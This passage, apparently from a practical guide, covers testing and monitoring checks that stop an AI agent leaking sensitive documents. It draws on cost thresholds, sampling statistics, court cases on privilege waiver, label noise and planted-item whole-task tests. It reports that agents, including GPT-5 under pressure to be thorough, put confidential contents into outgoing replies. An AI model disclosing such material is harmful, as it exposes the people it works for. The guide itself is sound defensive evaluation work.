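At 100 tasks a week, that is about five disclosures a week. With the same 2% prevalence, the share of tasks with a disclosure is 26% at 70% recall, 9.5% at 90% and 3% at 97%.

Assuming that an agent shares everything it reads is pessimistic, since it may read 50 documents and quote from three. But sensitive documents are probably more common among search results than in the mailbox as a whole, because a search for a customer's complaint also brings up the lawyer's memo about it. If 10% of the results are sensitive, a check with 95% recall misses at least one sensitive document in 22% of 50-document tasks.

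Errors are also correlated, because sensitive documents often come in threads and near-copies, and a check that misses one tends to miss the others. The average is still five missed documents per 100 tasks, but if they come five at a time, only one task in 100 goes wrong, and that task has all five misses.

Errors can also repeat from one task to the next. Suppose a memo turns up in 20 tasks and the check has a 5% chance of missing it. If the model decides independently each time, it has a 64% chance of disclosing the memo at least once. If it always makes the same decision about the same text, that chance is only 5%, but it would disclose the memo all 20 times. The expected number of disclosures is one in both cases. If a secret is worthless once a customer has heard it, the first disclosure does nearly all the harm, so the inconsistent model is much more dangerous. A company can reduce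 this risk by storing the decision to withhold a document and applying it to later tasks.

### Why a second check may add little

Two checks with 90% recall each would miss only 1% of sensitive documents between them if their errors were independent, because the second would catch 90% of what the first missed. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

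m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each check misses 10% of sensitive documents, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 5.5%. Among 2,000 sensitive documents, 110 would get through instead of 20. If both checks miss exactly the same documents, 200 get through, as they would with one check.

In the keyword study of 8.7 million documents, the classifier caught 75% of privileged documents overall but 39% of those the keyword list had missed. Adding it to the keyword list raised recall from 94.7% to 96.8%. If their errors had been independent, the classifier would have caught 75% of the missed documents and raised recall to 98.7%.

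A second check may also add false alarms. If either of two checks can block a document, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate independent of the other, the combined rate is 9.75%. The second check is therefore most useful when it uses different information from the first, such as a list of law firms' web domains.

### The probability at which to withhold

Let *p* be the probability that a document is sensitive, *Cm* the cost of a miss and *Cf* the cost of a false alarm. Sharing the document has an expected cost of p × Cm. Withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf. Withholding is cheaper when

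p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf,

which rearranges to

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

The rule can require withholding a document that is probably harmless. *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) gives the example of a responsive document with a 30% chance of being privileged. Disclosing a privileged document costs $600, and wrongly withholding a harmless one costs $150. Handing the document over therefore has an expected cost of $180, against $105 for withholding it, so a party should withhold it. At these costs, a party should withhold any responsive document with more than a 20% chance of being privileged.

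When the threshold is 1% and 2% of the documents in a collection are sensitive, a document about which nothing else is known is already over the threshold. The agent should therefore withhold everything by default and use the check to find documents that are safe to share. The check with 95% recall is good enough for this, because only 100 of the 93,200 documents it lets through, or 0.11%, are sensitive.

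At a cost ratio of 1 to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1% and the same check does worse than withholding every document. If a false alarm counts as one unit, the check's 4,900 false alarms and 100 misses add up to 4,900 + 100 × 1,000, or 104,900 units. Withholding everything would add up to 98,000 units, one for each harmless document. A company that accepts this ratio should not let the agent share anything from this collection based on the check alone.

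Many products offer a few settings instead of a probability. A company can compare them by how many false alarms each adds for every miss it avoids. In the second table above, going from 70% to 90% recall adds 7,840 false alarms and avoids 400 misses, or about 20 false alarms per miss avoided. Going from 90% to 97% adds another 7,840 false alarms but avoids only 140 misses, or 56 per miss avoided. If those were three settings of one product, a company that considers one miss as bad as 30 false alarms should choose the middle setting, and one that considers it as bad as 100 should choose the last.

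### Scores that are not probabilities

To apply a 1% threshold, the company needs a score that can be read as a probability. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the documents that score 0.9 are sensitive. Oard and colleagues note that logistic regression tends to produce calibrated scores, while some other classifiers produce badly calibrated scores or scores that are not probabilities. The usual way to convert these into calibrated probabilities is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of documents whose labels are known.

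Language models make the threshold harder to set. Review tools built on them often return a category such as "borderline" instead of a score, and an agent that decides what to leave out while it writes a reply returns no score. A user can ask the model for a percentage, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. Until someone has checked a sample, there is no reason to assume that two in 100 documents rated "2%" are sensitive.

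*When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, an earlier paper on the same problem by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, gives a simple way to check how often a program is wrong at each level of confidence. A reviewer reads a few documents that the program decided with high, medium and low confidence, and measures the error rate in each group. The error rates for scores in between are estimated by interpolation.

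To show that the rate of sensitive documents in a group is below a threshold of about 1%, the reviewer needs to check about 300 documents from the group and find no sensitive ones, as with the vendor's claim of 99% recall. When the US State Department checked its cable model a second time, reviewers disagreed with half as many decisions to declassify as the model had predicted. Near a 1% threshold, a factor of two could change the decision.

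Calibration also fails when prevalence changes. Suppose a company calibrates a model on the legal department's mail, where 10% of documents are sensitive, and moves it to a mailbox where 2% are. If each kind of document looks the same in both places, a document that scores 20% now has about a 4% chance of being sensitive. If the company kept its old threshold, it would withhold far too much, and it would share too much if it instead moved the model to a mailbox with a higher share of sensitive documents.

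### Choosing which documents people should read

The threshold allows only two options, withholding or sharing, but a company can also pay someone to review the document. Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur devised their 2018 method to decide when that review is worth the cost. The method applies to lawsuits, where a company can give a document to the opponent, list it on the log of privileged documents, or leave it out because it is not responsive.

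First, two classifiers estimate how likely each document is to be responsive and how likely it is to be privileged. The program calculates the expected cost of each of the three outcomes and provisionally picks the cheapest. It then calculates how much each document's expected cost would fall if a junior reviewer settled whether it was responsive, and subtracts the reviewer's $1 fee. Junior reviewers start with the documents that offer the largest net saving and stop when the next one would save less than it costs to read. The program then updates its estimates and repeats the process for privilege, with senior lawyers reviewing at $5 a document.

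With privilege as the only question and reviewers who never err, the rule is short. If the program would otherwise share the document, reading it saves p × Cm. If it would otherwise withhold it, reading saves (1 − p) × Cf. For a fee *r*, reading therefore pays when

r / Cm < p < 1 − r / Cf.

The researchers asked two lawyers and a technical specialist to estimate what the errors would cost in a real case each had in mind. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their answers using the formulas above, and assume the document is already known to be responsive.

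| | Cost of disclosing a privileged document | Cost of wrongly withholding one | Withhold above | Pay $5 for a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | $600 | $150 | 20% | between 0.8% and 97% |
| Second expert | $100 | $10 | 9% | between 5% and 50% |
| Third expert | $1,000 | $1 | 0.1% | never |

Under the third expert's figures, misses cost the most but reviewers are least useful, because a needless withholding costs $1 and avoiding one isn't worth a $5 review. Under the first expert's figures, reviewers should start with documents near the 20% threshold, where the expected cost is $120 whichever way the program decides. The expected cost is only $75 for a document at 50%, where the classifier is least certain.

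No public collection had labels for both responsiveness and privilege, so Oard and colleagues tested the method on 199,328 Reuters news stories, using 120 pairs of topics in which one topic stood in for responsiveness and the other for privilege. With the first expert's costs, the method had a median total cost of $73,000, compared with $94,000 for leaving everything to the classifiers and $248,000 for having people read everything. Reviewers read less than 10% of the stories. With the second expert's costs, the method saved about 2% over the classifiers alone. With the third's, it saved nothing because it sent no documents to reviewers.

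News topics are easier to recognise than privilege, so the dollar figures mean little for a real mailbox. The reasoning applies better, although it needs a correction for human error. With the first expert's costs, sharing an unread document that has a 2% chance of being privileged has an expected cost of $12, so a $5 review that made no errors would save $7. But if the reviewer misses a third of privileged documents, as the contract lawyers in the Redgrave study did with responsive ones, and wrongly withholds 3% of harmless ones, the review costs $5 in fees, $4 in expected misses and $4.41 in expected false alarms. The total of $13.41 is more than the $12 expected cost of sharing the document unread.

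The earlier paper allows for fallible reviewers, but its opening example shows how easily even specialists can overlook prevalence. It compares a manual review that finds 99% of privileged documents with a classifier that finds 80%. Manually reviewing the 50,000 responsive documents at $5 each costs $250,000. The paper counts 500 misses for the manual review and 10,000 for the classifier, which would be right only if all 50,000 documents were privileged. Elsewhere it supposes that 500 are privileged and that disclosing one has an expected cost of $2,000, based on a 2% chance of a $100,000 settlement. Then the manual review misses 5 and the classifier misses 100. Avoiding those 95 extra misses is worth $190,000, which is less than the review costs, so the paper's conclusion reverses.

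Prevalence affects the number of errors. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, found that it also affects which way of organising a review is cheapest and when reviewers should stop, as do task difficulty and collection size.

### What a miss costs in court

When a party hands over a privileged document by mistake, the worst outcome in an American court is waiver, which means the party loses the privilege and the opponent may use the document.

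In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, the defendants lost privilege over 165 documents because their keyword search was inadequate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2008) found that they had used about 70 keywords but had not shown what the words were, whether the people who chose them knew how to design a search, or whether anyone had tested the results. The plaintiff found the documents and reported them. The defendants had asked for a court-approved agreement that mistakes would not waive privilege, but they dropped the request when they got four more months for discovery, according to ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Disclosure Goof Waived Attorney-Client Privilege, Judge Rules*. The judge said the agreement would have protected them.

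Less than four months after that ruling, Congress enacted Rule 502. Its text and official notes appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). Part (b) protects a party that discloses documents by accident, if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly correct it. According to the notes, using advanced analytical software to screen for privilege may count as a reasonable step. A party doesn't have to recheck documents after handing them over, but it must follow up obvious signs of a mistake.

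Part (d) gives stronger protection because it lets a federal court order that disclosures connected with the case do not waive privilege, in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding. The order can apply no matter how careless the party was. A private agreement under part (e) binds only those who signed it. In a 2025 case described in JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, a part (d) order let Amazon take back documents it had not identified as privileged until a second review, despite the Federal Trade Commission's objection.

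Without an order, a party has to defend its process. In *Mt. Hawley v. Felman Production*, a 2010 West Virginia case, Felman tried to recover a sensitive email and 377 other documents. Decover's *GenAI for Privilege Logs* (2026), a vendor's account, reports that Felman had not sampled its production or run simple searches for documents it knew to be sensitive, and that its opponent noticed the email first. The court found that Felman had waived protection for the email. Gibbons Law Alert's *Mt. Hawley and the Cost-Saving and Practical Benefits* adds that Felman was slow to recover the documents after learning of them. In e-Discovery Team's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2010), the lawyer Ralph Losey argued that the cause looked more like a software malfunction than negligence. Even if he was right, a sample would probably have revealed a fault that let through hundreds of documents.

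A more recent New York case involved an automatic rule much like one a company might give an agent. According to Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute*, lawyers for the company Arena told their vendor to mark documents as not privileged if they contained both a privilege term and one of seven names associated with the other side. The lawyers presumably meant to release correspondence that the opponent had already seen, but a lawyer's private memo about a dispute also names the opponent. The court held that Arena had not taken reasonable steps and had waived privilege.

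In these cases, parties faced consequences for poor testing as well as for missing a sensitive document. Leaking the same memo may do a party little harm if it has a court order or can document its tests, but a great deal of harm if it has neither.

### Disclosures that nobody can take back

Rule 502(b) covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. It doesn't cover an agent emailing the lawyer's memo to a customer in the course of ordinary business, so the manufacturer would have to rely on other law. Before the rule, some courts held that any disclosure waived privilege, some held that accidental disclosure never did, and others weighed how careful the party had been.

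Even a party that wins its claim gets back only the document. The Maryland court compared a late order to closing a barn door after the animals have run away. Keeling and colleagues note that the two sides may also spend more money fighting over whether the document was privileged.

The price note has no legal protection of this kind, so the company has to estimate the damage itself. Suppose the customer spends $50,000 a month, hears of the 6% rise and orders six months' supply at the old price. The manufacturer loses $18,000. If a false alarm costs $10 of the account manager's time, the agent should withhold any document with more than about a one in 1,800 chance of revealing the rise. No model's score is likely to be reliable at that level, which is another reason to keep unannounced prices in a folder the agent cannot open. A note about warehouse staffing might cause $200 worth of embarrassment,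 which would put its threshold at about 5%, so the two notes need different thresholds.

### The cost of withholding too much

Lawyers who withhold too much also risk sanctions and must pay for a longer privilege log. In *Victor Stanley*, the judge observed that junior lawyers and paralegals tend to claim privilege too widely, and that when judges read the documents, far fewer often qualify than the party claimed. Decover puts the cost of a log entry written by a person at $5 to $15, so logging all 4,900 false alarms in the first example would cost $24,500 to $73,500.

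In their 2017 paper on when to review, Oard and colleagues suggest that the penalty for withholding too many documents may come all at once. They imagine a court that lets a party withhold 4% too many documents, then orders it to hand over everything. With 500 privileged documents, the party can make 20 such errors before it faces the same $100,000 settlement, an average of $5,000 per error. Because they assign only $2,000 to a miss, the threshold for withholding is a 71% probability that the document is privileged. The figures are invented, but they show that withholding when in doubt is not always the cautious choice in litigation.

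An agent's false alarms fall on the people it works for. In the first example, where the check would let a sensitive document out in 4.9% of tasks, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.98 × 0.05)⁵⁰ = 92%.

If every flag goes to the account manager, almost every reply will wait for approval, usually because of a false alarm. After a few weeks, many people would approve whatever appears, and the check would then protect very little despite its 95% recall. To bring false alarms down to one task in ten, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2%, far lower than any rate in the second table.

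The company can get closer to that by checking fewer documents. If the agent reads 50 but its draft draws on only three, checking just those three raises a false alarm in 14% of tasks, compared with 92% for checking all 50. This gives less protection, because the other 47 documents go unchecked even though the agent has already read them and may have acted on them.

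## Testing a check before and during use

All of these calculations depend on the check's recall and false-alarm rate, and the manufacturer can't safely use a vendor's or another company's figures for either. In the keyword studies, one list flagged 29% of the documents in one lawsuit, while its counterpart flagged 93% in another. The manufacturer has to measure both rates on its own files before the agent sends anything.

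A court may also want to see the results. According to the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), LinkedIn could defend its use of Relativity's review software because it had built a process around the tool, including sampling and validation.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The sample should come only from the documents that permissions and fixed rules leave to the model, since those are harder to judge than average. A program should pick the sample at random, because a manager picking examples from memory will mostly choose documents that anyone would recognise as sensitive.

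In a random sample of files, a contract that the agent opens every day counts as much as a newsletter it never opens. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles a similar problem by measuring the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, so that posts count for more when more people see them. The manufacturer could run its agent for a few weeks with sending switched off, then sample from the log of documents the agent opened. That sample would be a better guide to the leaks the manufacturer should expect.

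The deciding expert then reads every sampled document without seeing the machine's answer and records whether the agent may send it to a customer. The people who write the check's instructions should not see these documents. If they tuned the instructions on the test documents, the score would partly measure how well the instructions fit those particular documents. Conventus Law, a legal news site, describes the same precaution in lawsuits, where teams draw a separate validation sample to avoid "iterating on the control set".

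Once the labels are final, the company runs the check on the sample and counts how many of the sensitive documents it flagged.

### How many documents to judge

The calculation behind the 299 documents needed to support Relativity's claim of 99% recall works for any target. A check with a true recall of *R* flags all *n* sensitive documents in a sample with probability Rⁿ. For 95% recall, this probability falls below 5% when *n* reaches 59. Flagging all 59 sensitive documents in a sample of that size therefore supports a recall of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

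The table also shows how many sensitive documents the sample must contain if the check misses one or two of them.

| Recall to support, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Random documents to judge at 2% prevalence, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 700 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,950 |

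At 20 to 25 documents an hour, the expert would need about 120 to 150 hours to judge 2,950 documents and 600 to 750 hours to judge 14,950. Few companies will spend 600 hours testing a mailbox assistant. The figures in the last column are also slightly low, because about half of all random samples of 2,950 will contain fewer than 59 sensitive documents. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 59, the company would need to judge about 3,600.

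When the check misses several documents, a confidence interval is more informative than a pass or fail. The usual "exact" method, Clopper-Pearson, gives the range of recall values that could plausibly have produced the result. A check whose true recall was at the lower end of the interval would have only a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse.

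Lawyers' agreements about sampling often specify 2,399 documents because, as Oard and Webber explain, a sample of that size is always large enough to estimate a simple proportion, such as prevalence, to within two percentage points. It estimates recall much less precisely. At 2% prevalence, the sample would include about 48 sensitive documents. If the check flags 43 of them, its measured recall is 90%, with an interval from 77% to 97%. The Redgrave study's interval was nearly as wide because its 1,000 documents included only 73 responsive ones.

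A good check can easily fail a strict test. One with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of flagging all 59 documents, and one with 99% recall has only a 55% chance. After a failure, the company will be tempted to adjust something and test again until the check passes. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) criticises a common version of this in lawsuits. Reviewers sample the documents they have not read, resume the review if they find anything relevant, and stop when a sample contains nothing relevant. Repeating the test this way makes them more likely to stop because of a lucky sample.

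A check with 95% recall has a 5% chance of passing the 59-document test on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, each on a fresh sample. A company that wants to allow five attempts should require a clean result on 90 sensitive documents each time, which keeps the overall chance of wrongly passing such a check below 5%.

### Sampling the documents that the check lets through

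The company should also estimate elusion by having the expert read a random sample of the unflagged documents. The sample shows which kinds of sensitive document the software misses, which may suggest a fix. If three of the five missed documents are scanned letters, for instance, the software probably has trouble reading scans.

But when sensitive documents are rare, elusion can be low even if recall is poor. In the earlier collection of 100,000 documents, the check flags 6,800, of which 1,900 are sensitive. If the expert reads 299 of the 93,200 unflagged documents and finds none that are sensitive, this supports an elusion below 1%. But 1% of 93,200 is 932 documents, so recall could still be only 1,900 out of 2,832, or 67%. To support 95% recall, the expert would have to read about 2,790 unflagged documents without finding a sensitive one, almost as many as in the simple random sample.

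The test becomes even weaker as prevalence falls. If 0.5% of documents are sensitive, a program that flags nothing has an elusion of 0.5%, and a 299-document elusion test would find no sensitive documents 22% of the time. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives relying on an elusion sample alone as an example of inadequate validation.

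### Reading more of the risky documents

An expert reading a random sample spends most of their time on delivery notices. In stratified sampling, the company divides the documents into groups, or strata, that it expects to contain different shares of sensitive documents, and samples some groups more heavily than others. It then scales up the results from each group, so if the expert reads one in ten documents from a group, each sensitive one found there counts as ten.

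Oard and Webber give an example of a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. A search retrieves 5,000 documents, half of them relevant. With 2,400 judgements spread at random over the collection, the estimated number of relevant documents would fall between 3,172 and 7,190 in 95% of samples. If a tenth of the judgements go to the retrieved documents, the range narrows to between 3,583 and 6,622. About 1,360 judgements divided this way are as informative as 2,400 random ones. Giving half of the judgements to the retrieved documents loses nearly all the benefit.

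That example concerns the total number of relevant documents. For recall, Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that testers should generally judge more unretrieved documents than retrieved ones, especially when recall is high. Webber also warns that the simple interval for recall is wrong when testers sample the two groups at different rates. The company then needs a statistician or a standard program to estimate the uncertainty in each group separately and combine the two estimates.

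The company can divide the unflagged documents using clues such as a score just below the threshold or a lawyer's name. Suppose this puts 9,200 of the 93,200 unflagged documents in a "risky" group and 84,000 in a "safe" one. The expert reads 1,000 from each and finds nine sensitive documents in the risky group and none in the safe one. Nine in 1,000 implies about 83 sensitive documents in the whole risky group. The check caught 1,900, so its estimated recall is 1,900 out of 1,983, or 96%.

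If the sample from the safe group had contained one sensitive document, it would have represented 84 and lowered the recall estimate to 92%. Although none were found among the 1,000 sampled, the group could still contain up to about 250, so recall could be as low as 85% even if the estimate for the risky group is exactly right. In a task that Cormack and colleagues ran in 2010, reviewers read only about one in 1,090 documents from the largest and least promising group. The estimate for one topic was 2,544 relevant documents, with an interval from 479 to 4,608.

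Stratified sampling requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, but it doesn't require the clues used to group the documents to be right. Pinterest picks posts with a probability based on their views and a risk score, then corrects for those probabilities. Dobi and colleagues report that this raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 at the same labelling cost. When they made the risk scores much worse in a simulation, the average estimate barely changed, but the interval became 63% wider. A company that leaves the "safe" group out of its sample loses this protection, because it is assuming that the group contains no misses.

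### When the labels are wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the expert is always right. Suppose the expert reads 10,000 documents, 200 of them sensitive. The expert recognises all 200 but also wrongly marks 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones (1%) as sensitive. A perfect check flags only the 200 that really are sensitive, so it appears to have missed 98 out of 298, and its measured recall is 67%.

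With prevalence *π* and an expert who catches every sensitive document but wrongly marks a share *e* of the harmless ones, a perfect check's measured recall is

π / (π + (1 − π)e).

| Harmless documents the expert wrongly marks | 0.5% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 33% | 67% | 92% |
| 10% | 5% | 17% | 53% |

The figure in the bottom right corner comes from *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), which simulated language models labeling radiology reports. A company would face the same problem if it had a language model label its test documents to save the expert's time. Wrong labels are common even in widely used test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a full review of the training documents in a popular benchmark for sorting scanned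 documents found 9% to 10% of the labels wrong, depending on how one counts documents of mixed type.

If the expert misses sensitive documents at random, measured recall stays about right, although there are fewer sensitive documents to test on. But the expert and the check may well miss the same ones, which makes measured recall too high. Suppose 150 of the 200 sensitive documents are obvious and 50 are hard to recognise, and both the expert and the check recognise only the obvious ones. The check then has a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 75%.

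The least time-consuming way to correct wrongly marked documents is adjudication, in which a senior person rereads every document on which the expert and the check disagree. In a sample of 2,950 documents, 59 of them sensitive, an expert who wrongly marked 1% of the harmless documents would make a check with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate appear to have a recall of about 62%. The expert and the check would disagree on roughly 176 documents. Rereading those would take less than ten hours, remove nearly all the wrong labels and bring measured recall back to 90%.

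The adjudicator should not know which answer came from the machine, and should also review some documents on which the two answers agreed. Otherwise, the adjudicator will know that every document is disputed and may be swayed by the machine's reasons, as the expert in the Redgrave study may have been.

Adjudicating disagreements doesn't find sensitive documents that both the expert and the check passed. To find those, a second person has to judge some documents independently. The repeated messages in the 2010 privilege task did this. In another task that year, Cormack and colleagues had three people judge every sampled document and took the majority view. If each of three judges independently marks 1% of harmless documents as sensitive, the majority wrongly marks only about 0.03% of them. A perfect check would then have a measured recall of 99%, instead of 67% with one judge.

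Majority votes help less with rare documents that most judges miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. People who rarely see a positive case become more inclined to answer "no". Lawyers reading email may be less prone to this than the students were, but in a random sample with 2% prevalence they would see positive cases even less often.

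In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work and told people whether they had got those right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these images were cancerous than when only a fifth were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. A company could copy both methods by mixing known sensitive documents into the expert's pile, telling the expert whether they got those right, and asking for a probability for each document. It would leave the known documents out of the final count.

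If the company knows how often its expert errs, it can also correct the estimated prevalence with a formula from medical screening, which Dobi and colleagues recommend when false positives become a substantial part of the total:

true prevalence = (share marked sensitive − e) / (r − e),

where *r* is the expert's recall. In the first example, the expert marked 2.98% of the documents, and the formula gives (0.0298 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or 2%. It corrects only the total, though, and adjudication is still the way to find out which documents the check really missed.

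### Testing whole tasks

An agent needs a second kind of test, because a model that correctly identifies sensitive documents when asked may still put their contents in an email. The tester has to give the agent a complete job, such as answering a customer's question about renewal prices, and examine everything it opens, does and writes. The test system should intercept outgoing messages so that a failure doesn't become a real leak.

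Each test mailbox should contain planted sensitive items that a search for the task will return. Fu and colleagues used nine kinds in their workplace benchmark, including legal records, security details, unannounced drafts, personnel files, board papers and office gossip. A company could start from their list. Their simulator could also put harmless material in the same document as a sensitive item, as happens in real meeting transcripts. It helps to give each planted fact an unusual value, such as a price rise of 6.35%, because a simple search will then find any reply that quotes it. Someone still has to look for hints and paraphrases.

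The mailbox must also contain facts that the recipient needs, and in some tasks the planted item should be the correct answer. For example, the sales team could ask about the new price in January, or a customer could ask on 2 February, after the announcement. Changing only the recipient or the date shows whether the agent applies the rule or just avoids the subject.

Testers should write several versions of each request, including one that presses the agent to be thorough, because such ordinary pressure made GPT-5 leak more in the same benchmark. They should also run each version many times. If an agent leaks in 10% of runs, a single run will probably show no leak, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

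Repeated runs of one task say little about other tasks, however. Suppose the company runs 20 tasks three times each and sees no leaks. If all 60 runs were independent, this would support a leak rate below 4.9%. But runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. With *k* runs per task and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the number of runs that the test is really worth is

total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

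If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 60 runs are equivalent to 30 independent ones and support only the claim that the leak rate is below about 9.5%. If repeated runs of a task always give the same result, the 60 runs are equivalent to 20, and the limit rises to 14%. Extra money is therefore usually better spent on new tasks than on more runs of the old ones.

A language model can read the resulting messages and pick out leaks, but a person has to check its work. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the automatic judge's errors were missed leaks, so checking only the runs it flags is not enough. Suppose a judge flags 30 of 300 runs, and a person confirms all 30. The person also reads 50 of the 270 "clean" runs and finds four leaks. At that rate, the 270 runs would contain about 22 leaks, so the true leak rate is nearer 17% than 10%.

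Measuring the judge's own recall takes more work. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 confirmed violations are enough to estimate the recall of such a judge to within about 8.5 percentage points, if its true recall is around 85%. When violations are rare, finding 100 is the main difficulty. Planted items help here too, because testers can write leaking replies themselves and see whether the judge catches them.

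### Monitoring after launch

A check that passed in March can fail in June because the mail has changed or the vendor has updated the model. The company therefore needs to keep reviewing samples of what the agent sends, especially to outsiders.

Testing during use should not rely on complaints. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured share of views going to rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A customer who learns of a price rise early has even less reason to report the leak.

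Suppose a person at the manufacturer reads 300 random outgoing messages a month, and the normal leak rate is 0.5%. The reader will find an average of 1.5 leaks a month. If the company investigates whenever the reader finds four or more in a month, it will have a false alarm about once every 15 months. If the leak rate rises to 2%, the company has an 85% chance of noticing within the first month. A smaller rise would take longer to detect.

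Pinterest's system is a useful example for larger volumes. A language model labels a new sample every day, people check a random part of its work, and experts periodically supply new test items. The company records which model and instructions produced each figure. If the weekly rate moves by more than chance would normally explain, the system alerts a member of staff. The team then relabels the same posts and has experts examine the most influential ones before accepting the change as real.

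Checking flagged items a second time matters most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. An automatic count of an agent's leaks could be just as misleading in a company where real leaks are rare, unless a person confirms each reported leak.

Random samples can also miss a fault confined to one place, such as the one that stopped Microsoft's label rule from working in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The company can catch such faults by putting a harmless file with the top label in every kind of folder and having a program ask the agent about each file daily. It should also track how many documents the check fails to process and how often people approve the messages the check refers to them. If an account manager approves 200 messages in a row within seconds, human review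 has probably stopped working.

Some changes call for a new test before the agent continues.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a vendor's update to the old one | Recall on a fresh sample, and all whole-task tests |
| New instructions or a new threshold | Recall and false alarms on a fresh sample, and all whole-task tests |
| New kind of file, department or language | Recall on a sample of the new documents alone |
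| New tool, or a new type of recipient | Whole-task tests that use it |
| New law firm, lawyer or confidential project | Planted documents that mention it |

Companies should keep using a fixed model version where the vendor allows it, so that they can choose when to update. Dobi and colleagues insist on retesting at every model update because recall on their task varied by at least ten percentage points between models.

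A new kind of file needs its own sample because overall recall can stay high even if the check fails on that kind. If scanned letters make up 5% of the sensitive documents and the check misses all of them, overall recall can still be 95%. To support 95% recall on scanned letters alone, the expert needs to find 59 sensitive ones and the check has to flag them all.

After a small change to the check's instructions, the company can first run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 documents. If they disagree on 150, the expert can read only those 150 and see which version is right more often. This quickly shows whether the change has made the check worse. But it can't show how many sensitive documents both versions miss, so the company still needs the fresh random sample before it quotes a new recall figure.
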